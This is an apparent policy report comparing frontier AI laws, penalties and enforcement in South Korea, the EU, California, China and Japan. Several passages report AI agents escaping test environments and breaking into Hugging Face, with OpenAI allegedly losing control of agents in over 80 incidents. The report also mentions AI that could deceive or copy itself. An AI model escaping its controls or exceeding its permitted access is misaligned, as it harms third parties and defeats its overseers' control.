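The Commission's powers over general-purpose models go further at every step. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the AI Office can request information and documents, evaluate a model (with access to its source code where necessary), require corrective measures and impose fines. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach of its duties, without ordering it to comply first. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a corrective measure. Of these, only the last has an equivalent in Korea for a developer with Article 32 duties. The Commission can also accept a provider's commitments, make them binding and close the case.

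SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and a court decides. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the developer's own framework. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Developer B from the earlier comparison, with $50 million in revenue, must publish transparency reports, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't.

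California's Attorney General has to prove such a case, which takes technical staff. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

The table gives the maximum for a company with $10 billion in annual worldwide revenue, at 1,510 won to the dollar.

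| | Legal maximum | For $10 billion in revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** (disobeying an order) | 30 million won | About $20,000 | 0.0002% |
| **European Union** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million | 3% |
| **California** (SB 53) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation, $10 million for ten | 0.01% for one violation |

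The maximum Korean fine is about $20,000, which the company earns in about a minute. The EU maximum is roughly 15,000 times as large, and it would take 300 separate violations in California, each fined at the maximum, to match the EU figure.

The EU's €15 million maximum applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million. For developer B, that would be about a third of a year's revenue, though B would be unlikely to face the maximum because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. In Korea, B's maximum would be the same $20,000, or 0.04% of its revenue.

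### The European inquiry

The AI Office began using its powers quickly. By early September it had reportedly sent more than 30 requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Simmons & Simmons.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays the report and quotes a Commission spokesperson, who confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. In its requests, sent in October, the Commission asked for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

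The Act's research exemption is one obstacle. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned the reach of that theory in October.

Timing could also be a problem for the Commission. The Hugging Face attack took place in July 2026. OpenAI already had duties under the Act by then, but Article 101, which allows the fines, did not apply until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't punish it for conduct that ended before any penalty existed. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company hadn't corrected. An incomplete or misleading answer to the October requests wouldn't raise this problem.

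### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

That choice makes sense, because the state's emergency office had already said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so Bonta doesn't have to show dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure, closely watched environments, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. That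 could also violate SB 53, but only if OpenAI had put those policies in its published framework.

The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would equal the SB 53 maximum for a single violation. But courts can count very large numbers of violations under consumer law. In 2022 a Californian appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on a count of individual marketing communications. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and give up the profits from them. A company that defied an order to end such practices would risk being held in contempt of court.

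OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also promised to keep working with Bonta's office, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. But the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

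SB 53 led to a dispute within weeks of taking effect. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

No order or fine under Article 32 is publicly known in Korea.

### Too weak or too strict

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that Korean civil-society groups say the Act barely regulates AI, while companies say it regulates enough to make them less competitive. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, a Korean campaign group, points out that the EU bans some uses of AI outright, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, whereas the Korean Act bans none. The delay in fines was also disputed.

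The government presents its light regulation as deliberate. The International Trade Administration reports that MSIT calls its approach "minimum regulation". Jie reports that Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at MSIT, told reporters in January that the Act reflects "the most basic level of global consensus" and that the Assembly had passed it to give the debate a foundation. Kim said the aim was to let people use AI with a sense of trust, without stopping its development.

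Industry objections began well before the decree existed. In March 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* (2025) reported concerns that the vague wording could apply to every company developing AI. It also reported that the industry hoped regulation would be removed from the Act. ITIF warned that "blunt regulatory triggers" could constrain innovation.

The industry's claim is hard to sustain for frontier AI. The decree's three conditions limit who Article 32 covers, which resolves the fear that it could apply to everyone. No Korean developer is known to be near the compute threshold, so the duties place no burden on Korean developers for now and fall mainly on their largest foreign competitors. Companies have a better case about the transparency and high-impact rules, which do affect small Korean firms. They could also argue that extra paperwork might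 delay foreign developers' model releases in Korea, which would hurt the businesses that build on those models.

Park Jung-ho, an executive at the Korean company NewenAI, expects the EU's rules to burden Korean exporters but thinks such rules could make Korean AI more trusted and competitive (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*).

Oh's comparison with the EU's bans has little bearing on Article 32 either, because those bans concern particular uses of AI. A ban on emotion recognition at work wouldn't make a frontier model harder to misuse in a cyberattack. But the civil-society critics are largely right about enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls Korea's approach to enforcement "moderate". That is true for a start-up with 10 billion won in revenue, which would be fined 0.3% of it, but the same amount is negligible for the company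 with $10 billion. A flat maximum is therefore hardest on the small firms that the government most wants to protect.

Kim's argument supports having few duties, which is a reasonable choice for a country trying to catch up in AI. It gives much less support for imposing almost no penalty for breaching them, especially when the companies most likely to be subject to them are among the richest in the world.

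### Whether orders and publicity can deter

Complying with an order can cost a company far more than the fine. If the company with $10 billion in revenue earned 2% of it in Korea, it would make $200 million a year there. If MSIT ordered it to suspend its service in Korea, it would lose about $550,000 in revenue a day, nearly 28 times the maximum fine. The company could instead keep the service running and pay the fine, which is less than an hour of its Korean revenue.

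Most companies probably wouldn't defy an order so openly. Their Korean business customers would worry about relying on an unlawful service, and public bodies might stop buying from them. A Korean company that depends on MSIT for research money or computing power could also lose that support. A foreign developer with few Korean customers would risk less, and MSIT would struggle to collect even the $20,000 from abroad.

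Orders are therefore likely to work best when they are easy to obey. A developer told to submit a missing file will usually submit it, since that is much less trouble than a public dispute. But a developer told to withdraw its best-selling model has a strong reason to fight the order in court, and MSIT cannot threaten it with a large fine.

Publicity about a breach can add pressure. Korea's Administrative Procedures Act lets agencies formally publish violators' names where another statute provides for it, and the AI Basic Act doesn't appear to do so. MSIT could still mention an order in a press release, but a company might challenge a campaign to publicly shame it that had no clear legal basis.

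OpenAI's conduct since July gives some evidence for both views of publicity. Before California sued, the company had published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face attack and announced stronger safeguards. It was under heavy public pressure, although an investigation by Bonta's office may also have influenced it from September. But Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, and it disclosed only 27 of them publicly. If so, publicity improved how OpenAI handled the incidents people knew about, but it took an investigation to reveal how many others there were.

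Evidence of compliance with the domestic representative rule is less encouraging. A company can be fined for breaking this rule without first disobeying an order, yet only Anthropic was known to have completed the process of appointing a representative by August 2026. At that time, the grace period had removed the immediate threat of a fine.

Korean law already allows fines big enough to matter to large companies. The privacy regulator can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue, and in August 2025 it fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a leak that affected some 23 million customers. That fine was nearly 4,500 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. MSIT can't introduce fines that large by notice or decree, because the Act sets the maximum.

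MSIT could still make better use of its existing powers. When the grace period ends, it could write to every developer whose model has probably passed 10^26 FLOP and ask how the developer applied the decree's three conditions. A company could refuse to answer without being fined, but a refusal would help MSIT decide where to investigate first.

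## What Korea borrowed and what it may revise

The National Assembly passed Article 32 in December 2024 without a compute figure. The government proposed the figure in September 2025, and the Safety Notice came later. Different foreign texts existed at each stage, so the dates rule out some claims of copying.

| Date | Event | Could it have influenced Article 32? | Could it have influenced the 10^26 figure? |
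|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order uses 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold | Yes | Yes |
| 21 May 2024 | AI companies make voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit | Yes | No, they contain no figure |
| 13 June 2024 | EU adopts the AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 | Yes | Yes, as the alternative Korea rejected |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, which used 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
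| **26 December 2024** | **National Assembly passes Article 32** | | |
| 10 July 2025 | European Commission publishes the Code of Practice | No | Unlikely, since the EU threshold is in the AI Act |
| **8 September 2025** | **MSIT presents a draft decree with 10^26** | | |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | No | Only as a bill |

Korea can't have copied Article 32 from SB 53, which became law nine months later. Copying from the Code is slightly harder to rule out, because the Code's first draft came out on 14 November 2024, a week before an Assembly subcommittee approved the merged Korean bill. But Article 32 contains nothing specific to that draft.

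### Nineteen bills and one article

Of the 19 bills behind the Act, five came from the party then in government, twelve came from the opposition and two were joint, according to a Shin & Kim note of 30 December 2024. The note lists the sponsors but doesn't trace each article to a bill, so it is unclear who first proposed a compute test.

MSIT was studying the EU law at the time. Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* reports that a legal subcommittee of 20 experts held its first meeting on 16 April 2024. The agenda covered the content and implications of the EU AI Act as well as the direction of Korean legislation.

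The wording of Article 32 is better evidence of borrowing. Its phrase for training compute is almost a word-for-word translation of the EU Act's "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The American executive order used the phrase "quantity of computing power", without "cumulative". Korea's compute test therefore probably came from the EU, although "cumulative" is a natural word for a total and two drafters could have chosen it independently.

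The duties look less European. Article 55 of the EU Act requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity, and the Assembly left both out. The Korean duty to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle is closer to the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries issued in October 2023. Under that code, developers of advanced AI should "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle". South Korea isn't in the G7, but in 2024 it joined a wider group of countries that support the Hiroshima process. Still, this is standard risk-management language, so the similarity is only weak evidence that Korea borrowed from the code.

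The Act also had domestic causes. The Stimson Center points to iLuda, a chatbot whose operator suspended it within two weeks of its launch in 2021 because of abusive language, and to a 2024 scandal over sexually explicit AI images shared on Telegram. These cases help explain the labelling rules but not Article 32, because neither involved anything close to a frontier model.

Some Korean experts thought the Assembly had legislated too hastily. On 25 February 2025, two months after the vote, the Korean AI Law Society set up a committee to research amendments, with 65 experts involved, according to The Asia Business Daily.

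### What the Seoul summit left behind

South Korea and Britain hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, at which 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as the Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics. The commitments were voluntary. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models or systems across the AI lifecycle;
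- set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Seven months later, the Assembly created a legal duty similar to the first promise and left out the rest. The EU Code comes closer to the promises on thresholds and withholding, and SB 53 comes closer to the one on publication. A developer that keeps the promises it signed in Seoul therefore does more than Korean law requires.

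The Assembly may have considered voluntary promises sufficient for the other three, or it may have been concentrating on high-impact AI. The summit made frontier safety a familiar subject in Korean politics, but there is no clear sign that Article 32 was modelled on the summit's text.

### Where 10^26 came from

The numerical threshold is the best-documented borrowing in Korea's frontier rules. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of 12 November 2025, attributes the figure to advances in AI technology and overseas regulatory trends. The English version gives "the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard" as an example of those trends, and an annex names the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26.

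California's law can't have been the original source of the 10^26 threshold, because MSIT presented its draft three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Korean officials could have read the bill, but the number was already well known. The 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety-test results. SB 1047 combined the same figure with a training cost of more than $100 million. Neither was in force by September 2025, because President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a day before Korea promulgated its Act, and SB 1047 had never become law.

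By the time Korea adopted the American threshold of 10^26, it no longer applied only to future models. In October 2023, the threshold was far above Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, but by September 2025, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 was well above the threshold. Korea's requirement that a system use the most advanced technology partly restores the link to the frontier.

In its release, the ministry doesn't explain why it preferred the American threshold to the European one, beyond citing a general aim to promote AI and regulate as little as necessary. The training compute of LG's EXAONE 4.0 model would have had to grow almost 4 times to reach the EU's threshold and 37 times to reach Korea's. In 2025, the higher threshold therefore mainly spared foreign developers whose models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations, while giving Korean companies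 room to increase their training compute.

The ministry cites no foreign source for the decree's other two conditions, though it does cite foreign sources elsewhere in the same annex, for example when it notes that the EU Act also excludes national security. The two conditions may well be Korean additions, even though they resemble EU definitions. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reports that the government decided to finalise the decree largely as drafted.

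### Likenesses in the Safety Notice

Korea had many more foreign texts to draw on for the August 2026 draft of the Safety Notice. In BSA's translation, the draft defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, as does the EU AI Act. But the EU's definition closely matches an older one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of product-safety standards, so Korea and the EU may both have taken their definitions from there.

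South Korea's AI Safety Institute published its Korean guide to the EU Code on 16 July 2026, about a month before BSA commented on the draft, so people working closely with MSIT knew the Code in detail. But the draft's 24-hour deadline for incident reports matches Korea's own rule for hacking incidents, not the Code.

### American pressure

The United States has openly pressed Korea over digital rules, but mostly over laws other than those on AI safety. On 25 August 2025, two weeks before MSIT presented the draft decree, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In a joint fact sheet of 14 November 2025, Korea promised that its digital-service laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The fact sheet named network fees and online platform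 rules as examples, but not AI safety rules.

In 2025 the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration had already called the AI Basic Act both an opportunity and "a potential regulatory challenge" for American AI businesses. It also noted that the Korean science minister had reaffirmed a policy of minimum regulation that April, so Korea was leaning towards light rules before Trump's threat.

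American trade associations made more specific requests. CCIA (2025) complained that "AI business operator" was too broad a term and asked MSIT to separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that use it in their services. BSA (2025), in comments filed on 22 December, urged the ministry to suspend obligations on businesses. MSIT kept the duties and the numerical threshold, but by January it had widened the grace period, which gave BSA part of what it wanted. Korean companies had also asked for lighter treatment, so the change can't be credited to the American associations alone.

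Relations over AI have since looked more cooperative. In April 2026 the two governments opened a working group under a technology memorandum signed the previous October. MLex (2026) lists AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and space among the group's subjects and mentions no dispute over regulation.

American pressure probably strengthened a preference that the Korean government already had, but the evidence doesn't show that this pressure produced the 10^26 threshold. Governments rarely admit to such influence, so MSIT's silence is only weak evidence that there was none.

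### The working group

On 31 March 2026, ten weeks after the Act took effect, MSIT launched a group to look for ways to improve it. *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* (Lee, 2026) describes the group's work as an early review. According to DigitalToday, the group has more than 40 experts recommended by academic societies, industry associations, civic groups and the presidential AI council. They work in three subcommittees, one for academia and the legal system, one for industry and one for civil society. The plan was to identify problems in the first half of 2026 and develop proposals in the second.

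BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider three questions about Article 32. They need changes at different levels of the law.

| Question | August 2026 draft of the Safety Notice | What a change would require |
|---|---|---|
| Is cumulative compute still the right test? | Keeps it and adds counting rules | A decree for a new figure; an amended Act for a different test |
| Do the duties attach to models or systems? | Unclear, according to BSA | The Notice can interpret the Act, but only an amendment can replace the word "system" |
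| Who bears the duties? | The developer, or a company whose substantial modification brings AI into scope | The Notice can divide some of the work; an amendment could create separate duties |

ITIF considers the compute test a poor guide to danger and wants it removed, while some safety researchers think it isn't enough. At a seminar of the presidential AI council on 1 October 2026, Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that neither the high-impact category nor the compute-based one can adequately manage frontier AI, because it is becoming more general and unpredictable so fast (서, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*). Even if the group agrees that the test is flawed, it will still have to decide whether to cover fewer systems or more.

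A labelling bill that Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced in July 2026, as 안 reports, offers a possible pattern for the third question. It would give each company the task it is able to do: developers would have to mark AI output in a form that machines can read, and companies offering a service would have to mark it in a form that users can recognise. A similar amendment to Article 32 could require developers to test the model and other companies to manage the tools, data and permissions they add.

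### BSA's request to wait

On 24 August 2026, BSA asked MSIT not to finalise the Safety Notice until the working group had finished and the ministry had settled any resulting amendments. BSA wanted MSIT to then consult again on a new draft. It is unclear whether the ministry has replied. The Notice was still a draft when BSA made its submission, which is the latest date for which its status is confirmed.

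BSA's warning about wasted work is most convincing for modified models, because the group is supposed to study who should bear the duties. If MSIT made the draft's rule binding now, companies could rewrite contracts and build compliance teams for a rule that is dropped a year later.

However, waiting for every amendment could take a long time. The Act's first amendment took 203 days from the Assembly's vote to full effect. If the Assembly passed an amendment to Article 32 at the end of June 2027, at the same pace it would take full effect in January 2028, a year after the grace period could expire and three years after Korea promulgated the Act.

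Much of the Notice doesn't depend on the group's answers. Whatever test replaces compute, MSIT will need to specify what a safety file contains and who may read it, and set up a way to receive incident reports. The ministry could finalise those parts and leave the rule on modified models in the non-binding guideline. It can amend a notice without the Assembly, so a mistake there would be easier to correct than one in the Act.

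### What had changed by December 2026

Article 32 and its three conditions were still in place in mid-November, according to 김. The nine bills that 안 counted between 22 June and 3 August mostly concern security checks for AI in public bodies, the use of training data, labelling, the management of workers, and children. 안 describes none of them as rewriting Article 32. The closest is the bill to let the state designate high-risk models. Its lead sponsor, Kim Sung-won, also sponsored one of the original 19 bills.

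Amendments that promote AI have moved faster. On 13 October, 이 (2026) reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* that another had passed. The amendment requires AI training data from government projects to go into a shared public hub.

On 6 November the presidential AI council adopted a framework for future AI laws (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다*). Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, but defence and national security would get a separate law (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Stronger frontier duties would therefore most likely be amendments to the Act. The planned defence law wouldn't necessarily replace Kim Sung-won's bill. The Act excludes only AI used *solely* for defence or security, so it can still apply to a commercial chatbot that could help someone attack a power grid.

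The government's wider policy makes a much stricter Article 32 unlikely for now. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote in September that a country trying to catch up shouldn't slow down, but that it needs working brakes (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'"*). Nam reports that Ha Jung-woo of the presidential council wants Korea to be able to build its own frontier models, partly because an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June showed that access to foreign ones could end. If that effort succeeds, a Korean developer may eventually train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Korean companies would then have a direct interest in how MSIT answers the working group's questions.

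## Rules for the most capable AI in the rest of Asia

South Korea appears to be the only Asian country with a law in force that bases safety duties for AI on training compute. Its neighbours also regulate AI, China more strictly, but mostly on grounds other than compute. Japan relied on voluntary cooperation until November 2026, when its government outlined a bill that resembles the Korean, European and Californian rules.

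### Five features of a frontier law

The EU, Californian and Korean rules differ in most details, but they have five features in common:

- a trigger based on a model's training compute or capabilities;
- a duty on the developer to manage severe risks, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control;
- reports to the state about serious incidents;
- safety documents that the developer files or publishes;
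- sanctions for a developer that doesn't comply.

Korea has the weakest version, since its incident deadlines are still in a draft and a fine can only follow a disobeyed order.

A feature counts in this test only if it binds the developer of a frontier model. Voluntary frameworks and bills don't count, although they can show the direction of a government's policy.

The trigger is the most distinctive of the five features. Food companies also manage risks, report contamination, file documents and pay fines. A frontier law imposes such duties on a developer because its model is exceptionally capable, so a country could have the other four features without having a frontier law.

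This section describes Japan's position as of late November 2026 and uses the text of Vietnam's law that its government published in July. The information on China, Taiwan, India and Singapore dates from early 2026, and those governments may have acted since.

### China: a review before public launch

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC.

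In practice, Chinese officials review a large model before the public can use it. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing. The EU, Californian and Korean frontier rules do not require official approval before release, so China is stricter on this point.

The review is mostly about content. A technical document of February 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The other groups are discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also ask it at least 300 questions from a set that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

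These pass rates suit common, minor failures better than rare, catastrophic ones. A model could answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. The harm would be small if those answers were rude jokes about officials, but a single usable set of instructions for a biological weapon could lead to disaster. The 2024 document included an instruction for developers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it had no test for these dangers.

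Because the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public, they also leave a gap for frontier AI. A company that offers the public a small chatbot trained with 10^23 FLOP may have to go through the whole review. But a laboratory could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, connect it to the internet and let it write and run code without filing anything under the Measures, as long as it used the model only for its own research.

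China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are closer to Korea's transparency duties than to Article 32. Services must put a visible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The rules apply to models of any size.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article itself doesn't require anything of developers. The amendment also raised the law's penalties. A network operator whose security failures have especially serious consequences can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is about 70 times the maximum fine under Korea's AI Basic Act.

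China has two sets of rules on incidents. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Under separate CAC rules, in force since November 2025, network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. If an AI agent escaped from a test and damaged another company's servers, the duty to report under the CAC rules would fall first on that company, as the network's operator. The EU Code and the Korean draft place the reporting duty on the developer, which is more likely to know whether the same model is running elsewhere.

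The Chinese text closest to Western frontier rules is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It discusses people losing control of AI and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also proposes grading risks by an AI's level of intelligence and the setting and scale of its use. The framework is only guidance, but Chinese regulators could build a binding trigger on "level of intelligence", which is a capability test of sorts.

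None of these texts cites the EU, California or Korea as its source. The framework is presented as implementing China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Some Chinese developers have made their own promises about severe risks. Zhipu, for example, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

### Japan's law of cooperation

Japan passed its Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Practical Application of AI-Related Technologies, usually called the AI Promotion Act, on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. According to a Cabinet Office overview from November 2025, Japan introduced the law because it was behind in developing and using AI and many of its citizens were anxious about the technology. The overview also states the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

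The Act requires companies to cooperate with government policy. The state can collect information, investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. The Act imposes no fines. Developer C wouldn't break any specific safety rule in the Act if it released its model in Japan without safeguards against biological misuse.

Japan's Act draws on international principles rather than another country's law. Before the bill, an interim report by the government's AI panels proposed national guidelines in line with the Hiroshima process and also referred to the OECD's AI principles. Japan chaired the G7 when the group launched the Hiroshima process, and helped write its text.

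A system of cooperation needs a public body that companies find useful. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) publishes guides to testing and red-teaming, and in September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool. It signed a cooperation memorandum with Anthropic the following month. However, AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), puts its staff at only about 30 in March 2026 and the British institute's at about 200. An institute as small as Japan's can help willing companies but can't closely follow every new frontier model.

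Japan's government was still relying on cooperation in June 2026. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a news agency report, describes a draft revision of the national AI plan responding to the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The draft came only about six months after the original plan and proposed working more closely with developers and foreign agencies.

### The code for generative AI

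On 25 August 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office adopted a code of principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The code concerns intellectual property, although its title suggests a rival to the EU Code of Practice. The Cabinet Office mainly asks companies to publish an outline of the data and methods they used for training, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*.

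The code uses "comply or explain", a method from corporate governance. A company that accepts the code either follows each principle or explains why it does not. It publishes its answers, notifies the government and normally updates the answers every year. It should also answer certain questions from rights holders who are preparing legal action, such as whether its training data included a particular website. If users ask, it should tell them whether the data included material similar to something the AI generated for them.

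The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* isn't binding, and officials won't review what companies submit under it. Companies also don't have to disclose trade secrets or information about safety and security. C could therefore follow every principle without mentioning its biological study.

The Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, an earlier draft of this code, named the EU AI Act's measures on transparency and copyright as a reference, alongside Japan's codes for institutional investors. The final version mentions only the investor codes. It also dropped the draft's request for details of parameter settings and the model's reasoning process, and added the exception for safety and security information.

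The Japanese code is fairly similar in substance to the EU's duties for every general-purpose model, but it has no equivalent of the EU's systemic-risk tier.

### Japan's planned bill

Japan's approach began to change in autumn 2026. A Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October, proposed binding duties two weeks later, and issued a fuller outline on 18 November. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), a Nihon Jiji Shimbun news report based on the group's papers, describes the outline in detail.

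According to the outline, one reason for the change is that some AI companies refused to cooperate when the government investigated them under the 2025 Act. It doesn't name the companies or the investigations. It also cites growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted cyberattacks, the use of AI in chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, and serious harm from AI that behaves unexpectedly.

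The law would contain:

- a duty to take measures against the risks of AI;
- a duty to report serious harm, and to supply information when the state asks for it;
- a power for the state to recommend measures and then order them;
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order;
- a larger role for the AI Safety Institute.

The outline would cover AI that is capable of playing a central part in causing grave harm and that people in Japan use to a certain extent. It sets no figure for either condition. It suggests leaving out AI whose specifications make it low-risk, for example because it is specialised for one task. It would cover foreign services on the same terms as Japanese ones.

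Basing the duties on use in Japan makes the law easier to justify abroad, because it ties them to the Japanese market. But the number of users doesn't limit the harm a capable model can do. The start-up in the earlier example had few users, so it might escape the Japanese duties even if its model met all three Korean conditions.

It is also unclear how far the law would cover unreleased AI. The outline refers to providers of AI services, but a Kyodo report, relayed by the Chinese news site IT之家, refers to companies that develop and operate high-performance AI, which could include a laboratory testing an unreleased model. The Hugging Face break-in involved such a model, so the bill's wording could determine whether the law covers similar incidents.

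Under the planned penalties, as in Korea, a company that neglected its safety measures would be punished only if it then defied the authorities. The working group calls this an "indirect" penalty and considers it inappropriate to punish the development or use of AI directly.

However, Japan would go further than Korea in requiring companies to provide information. Under Korea's AI Basic Act, MSIT can't fine a company merely for refusing to hand over its test results. The Japanese outline includes a penalty for failing to report, which would help officials find out whether a safety measure was missing.

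The outline of 18 November did not specify the size of the penalties. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the version presented nine days later included fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), inspections of company premises and up to a year in prison for individuals. If those figures are right, the maximum fine would be about 31 times Korea's. The company in the earlier comparison, with $10 billion in annual revenue, would take in that much in about half an hour, so the prison terms and inspections would probably deter it more than the fine.

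Officials openly consulted Western laws. The working group's papers compare the compute thresholds and maximum penalties of the EU and California, and the outline refers to both jurisdictions when it explains why Japan should act. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account mentions no reference to Korea, although the Korean law is the nearest example and has a similar penalty structure.

The companies that gave evidence disagreed about how much law Japan needs. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts weren't enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted several countries to accept the same evaluation and report. Google asked the government not to impose duties before release, and to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer in the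 SoftBank group, warned that a law that didn't apply to foreign services would burden only Japanese companies.

Google's request has the same weakness as BSA's proposal in Korea, since limiting a rule to actual serious harm excludes early warnings. SB Intuitions makes a stronger point, which the outline adopts. The outline also places the safety duties mainly on the company that supplies the underlying AI, and urges caution about imposing the same duties on companies that only build it into their products. As reported, the outline doesn't cover companies that modify someone else's model, whereas Korea's August 2026 draft does.

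Japan's proposed changes to its AI law are not yet binding. A government panel presented the outline of a bill on 27 November, and the government wants to finish the text early and submit it to parliament, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

### Vietnam: rules based on risk in use

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026, less than three months after the National Assembly passed it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), most systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, but those in health, education and finance have until 1 September 2027.

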